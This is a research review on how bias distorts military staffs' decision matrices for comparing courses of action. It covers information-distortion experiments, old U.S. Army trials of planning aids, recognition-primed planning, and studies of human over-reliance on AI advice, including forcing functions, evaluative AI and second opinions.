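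Students chose an option 65 percent of the time when the first item favored it and 38 percent when the first item favored its rival. The distorted ratings of the later items statistically accounted for part of that difference. DeKay (2015) reviews several such experiments in *Predecisional Information Distortion* and reports that changing the order of information typically moves choices by 20 to 30 percentage points, sometimes more.

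The distortion in any single rating was fairly small. This table shows the average tilt toward the leading option in several studies that used a nine-point scale, on which "strongly favors" is four points from the neutral middle.

| Who was choosing | Options | Average tilt toward the leader |
|---|---|---|
| Graduate students and university staff | Two real wines | 0.43 |
| 431 students | Pairs of risky options in five settings | 0.46 |
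| 86 students, earlier facts out of view | Two gambles | 0.41 |
| 85 students, earlier facts in view | Two gambles | 1.16 |
| Professional salespeople | Two hypothetical restaurants | 1.37 |

In a matrix built on ranks, a tilt of half a point can move a plan up a full place on any criterion where the plans are close, though it probably does no harm where one plan is clearly better. Suppose a staff ranks an AI-made draft and one rival on five equally weighted criteria, and the lower total wins. The rival is clearly better on two criteria, and the other three are too close to call. If officers give the draft the benefit of the doubt on all three, it wins by 7 to 8 without being clearly better on any criterion. If they instead scored those three as ties, with each plan getting one and a half, the rival would win by 6.5 to 8.5.

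People can even end up choosing an option that they would otherwise consider worse. Russo, Carlson and Meloy (2006), in *Choosing an Inferior Alternative*, found that 41 percent of participants chose the inferior of two restaurants when the information was evenly presented, and 62 percent did so when it began with points in that restaurant's favor. Participants were as confident in the worse choice as in the better one. The inferior restaurant can't have been far worse, given that 41 percent chose it without the favorable start. Participants had themselves adjusted it to be as attractive as one they had earlier rejected, and tastes in restaurants can change. The result is best taken as evidence about close decisions, which are also where a staff is most likely to rely on a matrix.

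Most of these experiments used two options, whereas staffs often compare three. DeKay describes two studies with more. People choosing among four apartments viewed the leader more favourably and marked down the others by about the same amount. People choosing among six restaurants also viewed the leader more favourably, but they barely changed their view of the second-ranked one and marked down the rest more heavily the lower they ranked. DeKay notes that this is a strange use of effort for someone seeking the best option, since the lowest-ranked restaurants were never going to win. The restaurant result suggests that a staff's throwaway plan could end up looking even worse than it is, which would make the comparison look more decisive.

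In the three studies in *Preference-driven biases in decision makers' information search and evaluation*, people looked for a balanced mix of positive and negative information before choosing, but evaluated it in favour of the option they preferred. A staff could therefore gather equally thorough data on every plan and still fill in the matrix with scores biased towards the one it prefers.

### When the importance of a criterion shifts too

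Dan Simon and Keith Holyoak found much the same bias with a different method. They compared how people rated pieces of information before, during and after a decision. In their 1999 experiments, which used a legal dispute, people's views of the individual arguments shifted to fit the verdict they were reaching. Psychologists call this a coherence shift, because beliefs that were mixed at first come to support the same conclusion.

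Later experiments by Simon, Krawczyk and Holyoak (2004) bear more directly on weighted matrices. Simon (2008) explains that they studied how people build preferences within multi-attribute decision theory, the theory behind scoring options on several weighted attributes. As people made a decision about employment, their ratings of the attributes shifted, and so did the importance they gave to each one.

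The second shift matters because a weight should reflect the commander's priorities, whichever plan is ahead. If a draft is fast and officers come to like it, they may sincerely conclude that speed matters more than they had thought. Fixing the weights beforehand would prevent this, but the scores could still shift. Fixing the scores first would leave the weights open to the same problem.

A sensitivity analysis can also fail to reveal distortion. DeKay reports that people considering a risky decision, such as whether to evacuate after a warning that a dam might fail, sometimes distorted the possible outcomes so much that one option falsely appeared better whatever the probabilities were. The equivalent in a matrix is a favorite that ranks first on every criterion because the ranks are biased. It would win under every set of weights the staff tried, so the result would look very robust.

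Raw figures are of limited help because, as DeKay notes, people routinely distort their judgments of what even precise numbers are worth. Two officers can agree that a crossing takes six hours but disagree about whether that is slow. A commander who sees the raw data beside the scores can correct for the officers' leanings, but may have a favourite too.

### Remedies that don't do much

People can't correct a bias they don't notice. Russo (2018), in *Bayesian Revision vs. Information Distortion*, reports that researchers explained distortion to participants and asked them how much they had just shown. The participants' estimates had essentially no correlation with the real amount. An officer who claims to have set their preference aside may therefore be sincere, but the claim is poor evidence that they have done so.

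Warnings have also worked poorly. *Diverging Decisions*, which compares ways of asking juries for a verdict, describes research in which mock jurors distorted evidence in civil and criminal cases even after being told not to. It also points out that asking jurors for reasons may do little if they have already reached a verdict, since the same bias can shape the reasons. A staff that fills in the matrix after agreeing on a plan faces a similar problem.

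Russo reports that paying people increased distortion, even when they were paid to judge each piece of information accurately, apparently because the prospect of a reward put them in a good mood. In *Predecisional Distortion of Information by Auditors and Salespersons*, both professions showed substantial distortion. Holding people accountable for their decisions, much as a supervisor's review would, reduced it somewhat among the salespeople but not among the auditors. The auditors distorted less to begin with, so training or habit may help. Still, knowing that a colonel will ask questions at the briefing probably won't stop officers from distorting their scores.

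Practice had a modest effect. Over four similar decisions, the distortion that Miller and colleagues measured fell by about 40 percent, but the early leader influenced the final choice as much in the fourth decision as in the first. Four short problems in one sitting are a poor model of an officer's career, and the students got no feedback on how biased they had been.

The answer format may matter, but in ways that are hard to predict. In *What You Find Depends on How You Measure It*, Nurek and Kostopoulou (2016) asked 50 family doctors to think aloud while weighing patients' symptoms against two possible diagnoses. Half used a single scale to rate which diagnosis each symptom favored. The others rated separately how much it supported each diagnosis. Both groups were equally likely to play up the diagnosis they already leaned toward, but they differed in how much they played down the other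 one. So whether a staff scores each plan separately or records which plan is better could affect how much it plays down the less favored plan, without much changing how it treats the favorite.

Scoring one plan at a time against a fixed standard removes the arithmetic problems of ranks, but an early impression can still distort the scores. Bond, Carlson and colleagues (2007), in *Information distortion in the evaluation of a single option*, extended the research to people evaluating just one option. They argue that people form an early assessment of the option and then fit later information to it. An officer may score the rest of a draft generously after starting with its best feature, or harshly after starting with its worst.

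### Remedies that seem to work

The strongest result comes from judging what a fact is worth before linking it to any option. In a 2004 study by Carlson and Pearo, people considered detailed descriptions of the attributes and their possible levels before making the choice. Russo reports that distortion fell almost to zero, and DeKay describes it as eliminated.

Staffs could copy this in about half an hour. Before the first draft exists, the commander can say how good a four-hour crossing is, how much worse six hours would be, and at what point a delay ruins the operation. This produces the fixed scale that also stops extra plans from changing the ranking. There is little time to do this if an AI-made draft arrives during mission analysis. The method also covers only what people can foresee, so if the wargame reveals an unexpected problem with a plan, nobody will have agreed beforehand on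 how bad it is.

Another option is to hide which plan is ahead from the person doing the scoring. No one in these studies seems to have proposed this for military matrices, but every experiment with a control group like Miller and colleagues' depends on it. Their control students saw the same facts as everyone else, but the option names changed with each item, so the students had no running favorite to protect. A planning officer could likewise put each criterion on a separate sheet, shuffle the plans' labels, and give the sheets to different people. This would work best for figures such as fuel use or crossing time, and badly for simplicity, since anyone who has read the draft will recognize the plan from a description detailed enough to judge.

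The mediating assessments protocol has a weaker version of the same safeguard. Kahneman and colleagues want the people who rate one aspect of an option to be uninfluenced by each other and by its other aspects. A logistics officer who rates supply before hearing what anyone thinks of the fires plan has less idea which course of action is ahead, and so is less able to favor it. The safeguard weakens at the board meeting, where members go through the ratings in sequence and can change each one after hearing all those before it. Members can still have a favorite, even though a ban on general remarks stops them from announcing it.

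How a staff presents information also matters, though the experiments seem to conflict. Russo reports that distortion falls when people see all the data at once, because they have less opportunity to update their preference after each fact. In their second experiment, Miller and colleagues kept earlier facts on the page as new ones arrived, and distortion was more than twice as high as among students who had to remember the earlier facts. They think seeing those facts kept reminding students why they liked the leading option. These students' final choices were no more biased, possibly because they reconsidered once they could see all the facts.

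These findings are compatible if the problem arises when one option gradually builds a lead. A half-filled matrix on a whiteboard, with running totals, may be about the worst arrangement, because everyone can see which option is ahead before the remaining scores are in. Collecting the scores privately and showing the complete table at the end would avoid that and still allow the fresh look.

Reading one option at a time may help as well. In a 2006 study by Carlson, Meloy and Russo, some people read everything about one option before reading about the other. According to Miller and colleagues, the early leader then had no effect on the final choice, although the design couldn't show what happened to the ratings along the way. This seems to conflict with the advice to compare all plans on one criterion before moving to the next, which is meant to limit the halo effect. A sensible compromise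 might be for officers to read every plan in full before scoring anything, then score each criterion separately, but none of these experiments tested that combination.

Genuine disagreement is the last remedy with real support. Russo describes a 2012 study by Boyle, Hanlon and Russo in which groups showed no distortion as long as some members leaned toward each option. Once everyone leaned the same way, distortion rose well above the level for individuals. If two teams on a staff have each built a plan they believe in, the argument between them may therefore keep the scores fair. But a group discussion of the scores could be worse than asking a single officer if the whole staff has spent the afternoon improving one AI-made draft.

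Commanders can probably create some of that disagreement by assigning people to opposing sides. In a 2013 experiment by Engel and Glöckner, people assigned to act as prosecutor or defense counsel read the same evidence differently, and their predictions of the verdict shifted toward their assigned side even though they were paid for accuracy. Such biases can be useful when they oppose each other. The experiment suggests that an officer told to develop the southern crossing in earnest would come to see its merits, which is unlikely if the whole staff regards the plan as a throwaway.

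### The matrix that intelligence analysts use

Analysis of competing hypotheses, which Richards Heuer developed at the CIA, is the technique most similar to the decision matrix that has had its own trials. An analyst lists the possible explanations of a situation across the top of a table and the evidence down the side, then marks whether each item is consistent with each explanation. The analyst works across the rows, looking mainly for evidence against each explanation, and favors the explanation with the least evidence against it. The technique is meant to counter confirmation bias, the tendency to seek out and favor evidence for what one already believes.

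The results have been disappointing. Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami (2018) compared analysts who had just learned the technique with colleagues who had not. The trained group was better at telling which information was useful, but its probability judgments were slightly less accurate. Statistically combining several analysts' judgments improved accuracy far more than the technique did. Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019) found that analysts trained in the technique skipped some of its steps. They found mixed evidence on whether it reduced confirmation bias, and it may have made judgments less consistent. Whitesmith (2019) found no significant benefit against confirmation bias.

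These trials can't be generalised to every matrix, because analysts who skip steps haven't really tested the full method. Still, a method that trained people don't follow has a practical problem. The trials do undercut the assumption that using a matrix necessarily makes a judgment less biased. They also suggest that having several officers score independently may help more than having one officer score in great detail, as one would expect from the protocol's emphasis on noise.

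### Judging what is true and choosing what to do

Choosing a plan differs from testing a hypothesis in two ways. Whether an enemy brigade is preparing to attack is a question of fact, but which plan a staff should carry out depends partly on what the commander is willing to risk. A staff can also fix a weakness in its own plan, for example by sending more fuel if the plan is short of it, whereas an analyst who finds strong evidence that the enemy brigade has no fuel has good reason to doubt that it is preparing to attack.

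This difference limits what the intelligence trials can show about plans, especially on accuracy. Researchers can check an analyst's probabilities against a known answer, but they can't learn how a rejected plan would have gone. A fair test of a planning matrix would have to look for bias more directly, for example by giving similar staffs the same plans in different orders and checking whether the winning plan changes.

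The difference seems to matter less for the narrower question of distortion. Researchers have found distortion both when people judge what is true, as in diagnoses and verdicts, and when they choose what they prefer, as with apartments and wines. A military matrix contains both kinds of judgment. Estimating how long a crossing will take is a forecast, similar to the task in one of Russo's studies, where people estimated the chance that a resort hotel would fail and tilted each new piece of information toward their current leaning. Deciding whether an hour is worth a company's artillery support is a matter of preference. There is no obvious reason why a staff would be immune to distortion in either kind of judgment.

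The more serious doubt is how far an early lead affects the final decision. Doctors in several studies interpreted new symptoms as too favourable to their leading diagnosis, yet DeKay notes that in one such study later information influenced the final diagnosis more than earlier information did, and in another the order made no difference. He suspects that the way the researchers asked their questions gave the later symptoms more emphasis. If he is right, a staff could emphasise each fact that counts against the draft by asking several separate questions about it instead of entering it as a single low score.

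An AI-made draft also differs from the early leaders in these experiments, which usually led because of one favorable fact. A draft is complete and includes an explanation of why it should work. Russo reports that distortion grows with commitment to the leading option, so a persuasive draft could distort officers' judgment more than a single fact would. It could also distort it less if they distrust its source or expect to find mistakes in it.

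## Has structured comparison been tested on military planners?

The people in the distortion experiments were mostly students, with some doctors, auditors and salespeople, and none of them was comparing military plans. Researchers have run a few tests on officers, but these are old and small. The two most relevant to the decision matrix came from the U.S. Army Research Institute for the Behavioral and Social Sciences in 1978 and 1992. They give some reason to think that working through written steps helps officers explain a choice, but much less reason to trust the weighted total at the end.

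### Fourteen teams and two plans of attack

Fallesen, Carter and colleagues (1992), in *The Effects of Procedural Structure and Computer Support Upon Selecting a Tactical Course of Action*, put 28 officers into 14 two-person teams at Fort Leavenworth, Kansas. All but one were majors or above. Each team spent a working day on a scenario in which a division attacks in Western Europe. Each team received two plans, one with the main attack in the north and one with it in the south, and had to recommend one and justify it in writing.

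The researchers designed the plans so that a quick look would mislead. The enemy had more troops in the south, so the northern attack seemed easier. But it involved crossing a river at night, with few bridges and no fords, against troops dug in on the far side. A panel of experts had worked out a solution beforehand and preferred the southern plan.

Four teams chose their own method. Five followed nine written steps on worksheets, from gathering facts to wargaming the main events of each plan. They then scored both plans on measurable factors, such as losses and duration, and on "subjective" ones, such as flexibility and risk. They multiplied each score by a weight and added up the results. The last five teams followed the same steps with a computer that did the calculations.

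The researchers mainly judged the written justifications. A team could earn four points for seeing that an enemy reserve would be waiting in prepared positions, and three for recognizing the river crossing and the shortage of bridges.

| | Own method | Written steps | Written steps with a computer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teams | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Each team's score, out of 7 | 4, 1, 0, 0 | 7, 5, 5, 4, 1 | 7, 7, 6, 3, 2 |
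| Teams that chose the panel's plan | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| Teams whose knowledge observers judged adequate | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| Teams that made arithmetic errors in the matrix | Not checked | 4 | 0 |

The teams that followed the steps wrote clearly better justifications, and the computer made no further difference to quality. The evidence that they chose better plans is weak. Eight of those ten teams picked the panel's plan, compared with two of the other four. If the method had no effect, a gap at least that large in the same direction would occur by chance about 31 percent of the time.

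The way the experiment was run may partly explain even the better justifications. After the ten teams using the steps had listed the relevant facts, the researchers gave them the expert panel's list. It included the points that earned marks, which were the shortage of bridges and the enemy reserve blocking the northern route. The researchers wanted every team to start the wargame from the same information, and they acknowledge that this may have evened out performance. The four teams using their own method did not get the list, and the observers' ratings suggest they may also have known less to begin with.

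### What the weighted totals added

The matrix did little to separate the two plans. The teams' weighted scores for the north and south plans typically differed by less than 6 percent on the measurable factors. The subjective scores differed by at least 18 percent, and all ten teams chose the plan those scores favored. Fallesen and colleagues suspected that teams had skewed the subjective scores to match a choice they had already made.

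That suspicion is reasonable, but the pattern doesn't prove it, because a team that honestly thought the northern plan was riskier would also have scored it lower on risk and then rejected it. The subjective scores also seem to have helped. Three teams would have recommended the northern plan if they had counted only what they could measure, but all three chose the southern plan, as the expert panel had.

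The measurable scores were so close partly because the teams were guessing. They rated their confidence in their own battle forecasts at about 2 on a five-point scale, or "not very confident". Six teams expected the northern attack to be quicker, three expected the southern, and one expected no difference. The panel estimated 47 hours for the northern attack and 33 for the southern.

Adding up scores also hid the main danger in the northern plan, which was the combination of a river, darkness, a lack of bridges and a dug-in enemy. Each might lower a plan's score by a point or two on separate criteria, but together they could stop the attack. A total for the whole battle can also hide a disaster at one river. The experts' own weighted scores did not separate the plans well either. According to Fallesen and colleagues, teams distinguished the plans better when they looked for reasons one might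 fail, which is closer to a screening test than to a weighted comparison.

The experiment also offers some evidence on early favorites. Thirteen of the 14 teams reached a conclusion earlier than the Army's procedure calls for, and four did so before half their time was up. In five of the ten teams using the steps, at least one officer later switched, and four of those five teams ended up with the panel's plan. The researchers concluded that early decisions did no harm. The switches show that officers can change their minds, but not that their early views had no effect on the scores. Unlike in the distortion experiments, nobody compared their scores with those of officers who had no favorite.

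The order of the plans gives a slightly better test. Half the teams received guidance that listed the northern plan first, and the other half received guidance that listed the southern plan first. In the team-by-team results, five of the seven teams in each group chose the southern plan, so the order made no visible difference. But with seven teams in each group, only a very large effect would have shown up. Listing a plan first also favors it much less than presenting it as a finished draft with a timeline and a sketch.

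### A scoring aid from 1978

The Army Research Institute had tried a more sophisticated matrix 14 years earlier. *A Prototype Aid for Evaluating Alternative Courses of Action for Tactical Engagement* (Kibler, Watson and colleagues, 1978) describes a program for the IBM 5100, an early portable computer. Officers scored each plan on 24 factors, grouped under terrain, enemy forces, own forces, weather and risk. The best plan on each factor got 100 and the worst got 0.

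The Army's 2020 relative value method uses the same scale, which can count one gallon of fuel as much as thirty lives. The 1978 program addressed this problem through the weights. Officers rated how much the difference between the best and worst plans on fuel mattered to the mission, rather than how important fuel was in general. If the plans differed by only a gallon, fuel would get a weight near zero.

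The program also included a sensitivity analysis, which searched for the smallest combined change in the weights that would bring another plan level with the leader. In a sample printout, the runner-up caught up only when the weight on "own forces" fell from about 50 percent to about 3 percent and the other four weights rose. An officer could see from this that no reasonable disagreement about the weights would change which plan ranked first.

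The same method shows that the result in the Army's 2016 sample matrix is fragile. If only one weight changes, it has to move by a full point to produce a tie. But a tie also results from lowering the weights for simplicity, maneuver and fires by a sixth of a point each and raising those for civil control and mass by a quarter of a point each. Few commanders could say that their weights reflect their priorities more precisely than that.

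The program's trials were much weaker than its design, and they had no comparison group. Five officers tried it informally, and 11 more then provided data in sessions at Fort Leavenworth in May 1978. Of the eight officers who ranked three plans both before and after using the aid, only one changed the ranking. It is unclear from the trial whether the other seven had judged well from the start or had entered numbers that fitted what they already thought.

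The Army's staff college had a preferred ranking for each of the two scenarios, but comparing the officers' rankings with these was inconclusive. Three of four officers agreed with the college on one scenario, and one of four did on the other. More of the officers had worked in class with the scenario that drew more agreement. After using the aid, officers listed a total of 49 factors they had considered, up from 31 before. But they had just read a list of 24 factors, so the increase may partly reflect memory.

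Ten officers completed the exercise twice, once on paper and once on the computer. They put the three plans in the same order on a given factor only 65 percent of the time, but eight of the ten produced the same overall ranking both times. Random errors in single cells may have canceled out, which would support using a matrix. An officer's general preference may also have influenced the overall ranking both times. Kibler and colleagues found that officers had particular trouble with the weights, because they tended to slip back into rating how important a factor was in general.

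### The case for developing one plan

Some researchers think these procedures ask experienced officers to work in the wrong way. Naturalistic decision research studies how experts decide in their own jobs, often under time pressure. Its best-known theory is the psychologist Gary Klein's recognition-primed decision model. In this model, an experienced commander recognizes a situation as a familiar type, which brings a workable response to mind. The commander imagines carrying it out. If they foresee a problem, they adjust the response or think of another; otherwise they adopt it. They rarely compare several options side by side. The economist Herbert Simon had earlier called this kind of choice "satisficing", which means taking the first option that is good enough.

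John Schmitt and Klein turned the theory into a planning procedure, the recognitional planning model. The commander and staff settle on one course of action early, work out its details, wargame it and repair it. Schmitt and Klein based the model on exercises at Army, Marine and naval command posts, where they concluded that staffs usually ignored the formal procedures to work faster. According to Ross, Klein and colleagues in *The Recognition-Primed Decision Model* (2004), planners who see the model often say, "We're already doing this."

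That reaction suggests that the model describes planners accurately. It is poor evidence that they plan well, since people can be used to planning badly. Klein and Schmitt were also arguing for their own model.

The most relevant experiments come from Peter Thunholm, a Swedish officer who took a psychology degree to study planning. Swedish Defence University's *He wants to contribute to improving the work of the Armed Forces* (2021) traces his interest to a staff-course thesis on how experienced leaders decide in real situations. In his doctoral research, he compared developing several options with developing only one. Under time pressure, the officers who developed several did not produce better plans.

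This result counts against the claim that comparing options reliably improves a plan when time is short. Its implications for a staff with a whole day are less clear. Officers who develop three plans under time pressure have less time for each, so comparison improves the final plan only if its benefit outweighs that loss. The result also concerns only the quality of plans. A staff could produce an equally good plan with or without comparing options and still treat a proposed alternative unfairly.

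Ross and colleagues report that Sweden's army adopted a variant of the recognitional model, and that the country's defense college taught tactical planning with that model alone. More recently, *Rethinking Military Planning* describes Thunholm's method, called Planning Under Time-pressure, as a quick and intuitive process used mainly at lower tactical levels. In *Concepts for intuitive and abbreviated planning procedures*, Bryant (2005) examined whether a similar approach could make planning easier and more effective in Canada. An army's decision to adopt a method shows that its officers found it usable, which matters a great deal in the field, but it doesn't test how good the resulting plans are.

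The 1992 experiment can't settle the dispute either. Its scenario put officers who followed their gut reactions at a disadvantage, and the teams that used their own methods split evenly between the two plans. But few of the officers had served on a division's staff, so most were not the experienced planners whose instincts Klein trusts. Fallesen and colleagues expected that experts would have spotted the risks more readily and would not have tolerated such a slow procedure, but they didn't test either prediction.

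### What staffs do outside the laboratory

Both Army experiments gave officers the plans to compare. This made the results easier to score, but it left out the stage at which a staff develops its own plans and can avoid a real comparison by including weak alternatives. In 1978, Kibler and colleagues explicitly assumed that every plan was a serious contender. They set aside the case of a leading plan "with weak alternatives thrown in for exercise purposes", and wrote that a decision aid would hardly be needed in that case.

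Brender was still complaining about throwaways in 2025. Besides teaching, he had served as chief of operations for the National Training Center at Fort Irwin, so he had good opportunities to see them. He argues that the staff should develop all three plans properly, even though it will discard two, because only a sound plan can still serve as a branch or deception plan after the commander rejects it.

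This is a good argument for developing real alternatives, but it doesn't depend on the matrix. A staff could develop three sound plans, let the commander choose one by instinct, and keep the other two for later. None of these studies counted how often staffs actually use a rejected plan, or how often they invent a throwaway plan. Both figures would help a lot in judging whether the extra work is worthwhile.

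A commander who directs a plan at the start may have recognized a workable answer, and the staff then adds two throwaway plans because the procedure requires them. Brender and the naturalistic researchers who support Klein would agree that the throwaways waste time. The researchers would drop the requirement, while Brender would have the staff meet it properly.

Officers have also long disagreed about what should go into the matrix. For his thesis, *Tactical Decision Making*, Army major Davis (1993) reviewed American and foreign doctrine, related writing and lessons from the Army's training centers, and found no agreement on how to choose or use evaluation criteria. In the process he set out, staffs chose the criteria only after wargaming the plans, when they came to compare them. He described the matrix as the means by which a staff "justifies a recommended COA to the commander". That could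 simply mean giving the commander reasons, but it could also describe a staff defending a choice it has already made.

Davis proposed a standard set of criteria for infantry battalions and applied it to one training scenario with two plans. He thought the criteria were ready for teaching, but wanted further research and field tests before units across the Army used them.

### When the first plan comes from a machine

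The case for trusting recognition depends on where the first plan comes from. A commander who has planned and fought many river crossings may be right to act on the first idea that comes to mind, because experience produced it. If a language model drafts the plan before the commander has thought about the problem, the plan does not draw on that experience. The draft may still feel familiar, possibly because it uses the right vocabulary and format. The case for trusting an expert's first idea therefore only weakly supports accepting a model's first draft.

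This is an inference from Klein's theory. None of the studies above tested it, because they all predate planning with language models. Part of the theory should still apply, because an experienced officer can imagine carrying out someone else's plan and notice where it would fail, as officers do whenever a plan arrives from a higher headquarters. But checking a plan this way only finds faults in that plan, and won't necessarily bring to mind the different plan the officer would have thought of themselves.

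If that is right, a commander could recover some of the benefit by sketching a plan before opening the draft. The sketch might take ten minutes and fit on half a page. The staff would have at least one alternative based on someone's experience, and the commander would have a reason to take it seriously.

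## Do people weigh an AI's proposal more fairly when alternatives are set beside it?

A commander who sketches a plan before opening an AI's draft is using a cognitive forcing function, a step that makes people think for themselves before they accept an answer. Researchers have tested several such steps on people who receive AI advice. They have also tested designs that show users other options by laying out the evidence on every option, adding a second opinion, or having the AI argue against the user's choice.

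Over-reliance means following AI advice that is wrong, and under-reliance means rejecting AI advice that is right. A staff that rejected every AI-made plan would never over-rely, so a fall in over-reliance doesn't by itself show better judgment. In most of these experiments, the designs that reduced over-reliance also increased under-reliance, and whether that improved decisions overall depended largely on how often the AI was right.

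### Making people think first

In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) showed 199 online workers pictures of meals and asked them to find the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and replace it with a low-carbohydrate one of similar flavor. A simulated AI suggested an answer and got the first step wrong in a quarter of cases. Some people saw its suggestion and explanation immediately. Others had to ask for the suggestion, make their own choice before seeing it, or wait 30 seconds for it.

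These three forcing steps cut over-reliance on the AI from 64 to 48 percent when people chose which ingredient to remove. For the whole decision, which included choosing a replacement, over-reliance fell only from 30 to 26 percent, which could be chance. When the AI was wrong, people still did best without it, removing the right ingredient 49 percent of the time with no AI, 27 percent with a forcing step, and 8 percent with plain advice.

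Across all the questions, however, the forcing steps made almost no difference. People removed the right ingredient 57 percent of the time with the steps and 56 percent without. Since people did better when the AI was wrong, they probably did worse when it was right. A rough calculation from the adjusted averages suggests that accuracy on the questions the AI got right fell from about 72 to 67 percent.

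Buçinca and colleagues also report that people gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance most, though average ratings differed only modestly. People found the forcing steps more complex, but the differences in trust and in willingness to use the system were small enough to be due to chance. People who liked and trusted the system more did worse when its advice was wrong, and this pattern was clearer than the differences in ratings. The forcing steps clearly improved performance on the whole decision only for people who enjoy demanding mental work.

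The steps only delayed or withheld a single recommendation, so none of them required anyone to compare alternatives. Choosing first was not detectably better than waiting 30 seconds, so some of the benefit may come from the pause itself.

Experts who decide before seeing an AI's advice may also give it too little weight. *Towards the New XAI* (Le, Miller and colleagues, 2024) describes studies in which radiologists who had already read an X-ray themselves made less use of an AI's advice, even though the AI was more accurate. A commander who has spent ten minutes sketching a plan might likewise become attached to it and dismiss a better draft from an AI.

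### Evidence for and against every option

In *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, the computer scientist Tim Miller (2023) argues that forcing steps don't solve the basic problem, because the AI's explanation still supports a single answer. He compares two imaginary friends. Bluster always tells you which decision is right and defends it. Prudence asks what you are thinking of doing, then gives you the evidence for and against it. Miller wants software to behave like Prudence, an approach he calls evaluative AI.

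In his example, a doctor is examining a skin lesion that could be any of seven conditions. The tool first highlights three likely ones without showing which it rates most likely. The doctor chooses one to investigate, such as basal cell carcinoma. The tool then lists the evidence for it (the lesion is on the back, has scarring and sometimes bleeds) and against it (the lesion is asymmetric, itches and has recently changed color). The doctor can move on to another condition or have the tool compare any two. The doctor makes the diagnosis when ready, and the tool never has to give its own answer.

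An ordinary explanation might give the doctor reasons to prefer the recommended diagnosis over the others, but it wouldn't include the strongest reasons for choosing a different one. A planning tool that recommended the northern bridge could likewise explain why the southern bridge was slower without mentioning that its far bank was firmer. Under Miller's approach, officers would see the strengths and weaknesses of both bridges.

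Miller doesn't think people should start with a blank mind. He cites a 2003 study by Rudolph in which the trainee anesthesiologists who did best formed an early view and then looked for evidence against it. Those who fixated on their first idea did poorly, and those who kept every option open did not do much better. This fits Klein's account of how experienced commanders work, and the 1992 Fort Leavenworth finding about looking for ways a plan might fail.

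Miller acknowledges that the approach probably demands more mental effort than a recommendation, and that people who ignore explanations may ignore evidence too. He recommends it for important, infrequent decisions where there is time to explore. In his assessment, it doesn't help people decide how much they value each outcome, so a commander would still have to set the weights.

All but three of more than 100 people at one of his talks said they would prefer Prudence. This is weak evidence about what people would use, because the audience was choosing between two descriptions. *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025), a clinical case study, warns that decision makers may prefer the ease of a simple recommendation.

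### Testing evaluative AI

Le and colleagues ran what they believe was the first controlled test of the idea. They asked 302 people online to judge whether each of 12 houses would sell for a low, medium or high price. A statistical model, which was wrong about half the houses, rated how strongly features such as age and location counted for or against each price.

One group saw the model's answer and the evidence on it. A second group saw the same evidence but not the answer. A third saw the evidence on all three prices and no recommendation, as Miller proposes.

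| | Answer and its evidence | Evidence only, answer hidden | Evidence on every price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over-reliance | 73.9% | 54.2% | 53.3% |
| Under-reliance | 17.8% | 41.3% | 24.4% |
| Error score (lower is better) | 0.290 | 0.295 | 0.267 |
| Average time | 17.9 min | 18.6 min | 18.1 min |

The middle column helps to show what the alternatives contributed. Hiding the answer cut over-reliance by about 20 points whether or not people saw evidence on the other prices. Under-reliance was 17 points lower when people had that evidence. So the alternatives seem to have helped mainly by letting people recognize when the model was right, which is not the benefit one would expect if the worry is anchoring.

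The third group also took no longer than the others, so extra time doesn't explain its better error score. In a second experiment, 95 people explained their choices in writing. For all but two of the 12 houses, those who saw evidence on every price used it more often than the other groups did. Some clearly compared the options. One noted that the evidence for low and medium was about equally strong, then chose medium because it was more balanced.

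The researchers counted people in the second and third groups as over-relying on the model if they reached the same wrong answer it did, even though they never saw its answer. No group worked without help from the model, so some of those people might have made the same mistake anyway.

A more serious problem for planners is that all the evidence came from the same faulty model. For one house, it pointed strongly to a medium price when the true price was high, and everyone who saw the evidence chose medium. A staff could be misled in the same way if a language model's list of pros and cons for every river crossing left out whether the far bank would hold tanks.

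### When the trade is worth making

In this experiment, showing participants evidence on every price instead of a recommendation led to an average of about 1.2 fewer wrong acceptances and 0.4 more wrong rejections per person over the 12 houses. This reduced errors overall, but the model was wrong half the time. If the same rates applied to a model that was right 90 percent of the time, people would make about two fewer wrong acceptances and six more wrong rejections over 100 houses. The two effects would balance if the model were right about 76 percent of the time.

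This is only a rough guide, because people would probably treat a better model differently. But an experiment that varied the AI's accuracy points to the same conclusion. In *Beyond Recommender* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), 140 people sorted 20 short news items into business, entertainment or politics, a task people get about 80 percent right unaided. Half the groups had an AI that was right 90 percent of the time, and the rest had one that was right 65 percent of the time. Everyone was told their AI's accuracy and gave their own answer before seeing its help.

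With the better AI, people did best when it simply recommended an answer. With the worse one, they over-relied on it less when it gave evidence for and against each category. Their accuracy also tended to be higher then, but the difference from plain recommendations was small enough to be due to chance.

Counting errors this way treats both kinds as equally bad, which they rarely are in planning. Approving an AI-made plan that fails at the river could kill hundreds of people. Rejecting a good plan does little harm if the staff chooses another that is nearly as good, but a lot if the alternative is a weak one included only for comparison. A commander with sound alternatives can therefore reasonably be more suspicious of the draft than the error count alone would justify.

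### A second opinion

A headquarters could also ask a second officer or AI system for a recommendation. *Does More Advice Help?* (Lu, Wang and Yin, 2024) tested second opinions in three experiments in which people judged whether film reviews were positive or negative. The AI was right about 15 of the 20 reviews.

In the first experiment, some of the 428 participants also saw another worker's verdict on every review. Over-reliance fell, and fell most when the second opinions often disagreed with the AI. Under-reliance rose in every group that saw second opinions, and accuracy didn't change significantly. Where the second opinions agreed with the AI most often, over-reliance fell by 12 points and under-reliance rose by 6. Since the AI was right three times as often as it was wrong, the effects of those changes on accuracy roughly cancel out.

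The second opinions were not very good, which may explain some of this. Based on the agreement rates that Lu and colleagues report, the workers who agreed most with the AI were right about 72 percent of the time. Those who agreed least were right about 42 percent of the time, which is worse than a coin toss, so people who listened to them had little chance of improving. A weak second opinion is somewhat like a throwaway plan, except that here it made people doubt the AI, while a throwaway plan makes the favorite look better.

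People took longer when they saw second opinions that often disagreed with the AI, but there is little sign that they used the extra time to work out who was right. Disagreement made them rely less on the AI, whether the AI was right or wrong. Lu and colleagues suspect that people used the disagreement as a quick way to judge how good the AI was overall. The second opinions came without reasons, so people could compare only the verdicts. The researchers suggest that adding reasons might help.

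A second experiment, with 516 people, attributed the same opinions either to another worker or to another AI, and the label made no significant difference. This is mildly encouraging for a staff with two AI systems and few spare officers. But the result doesn't show that two AI systems would make different mistakes, because every "AI" opinion came from a person.

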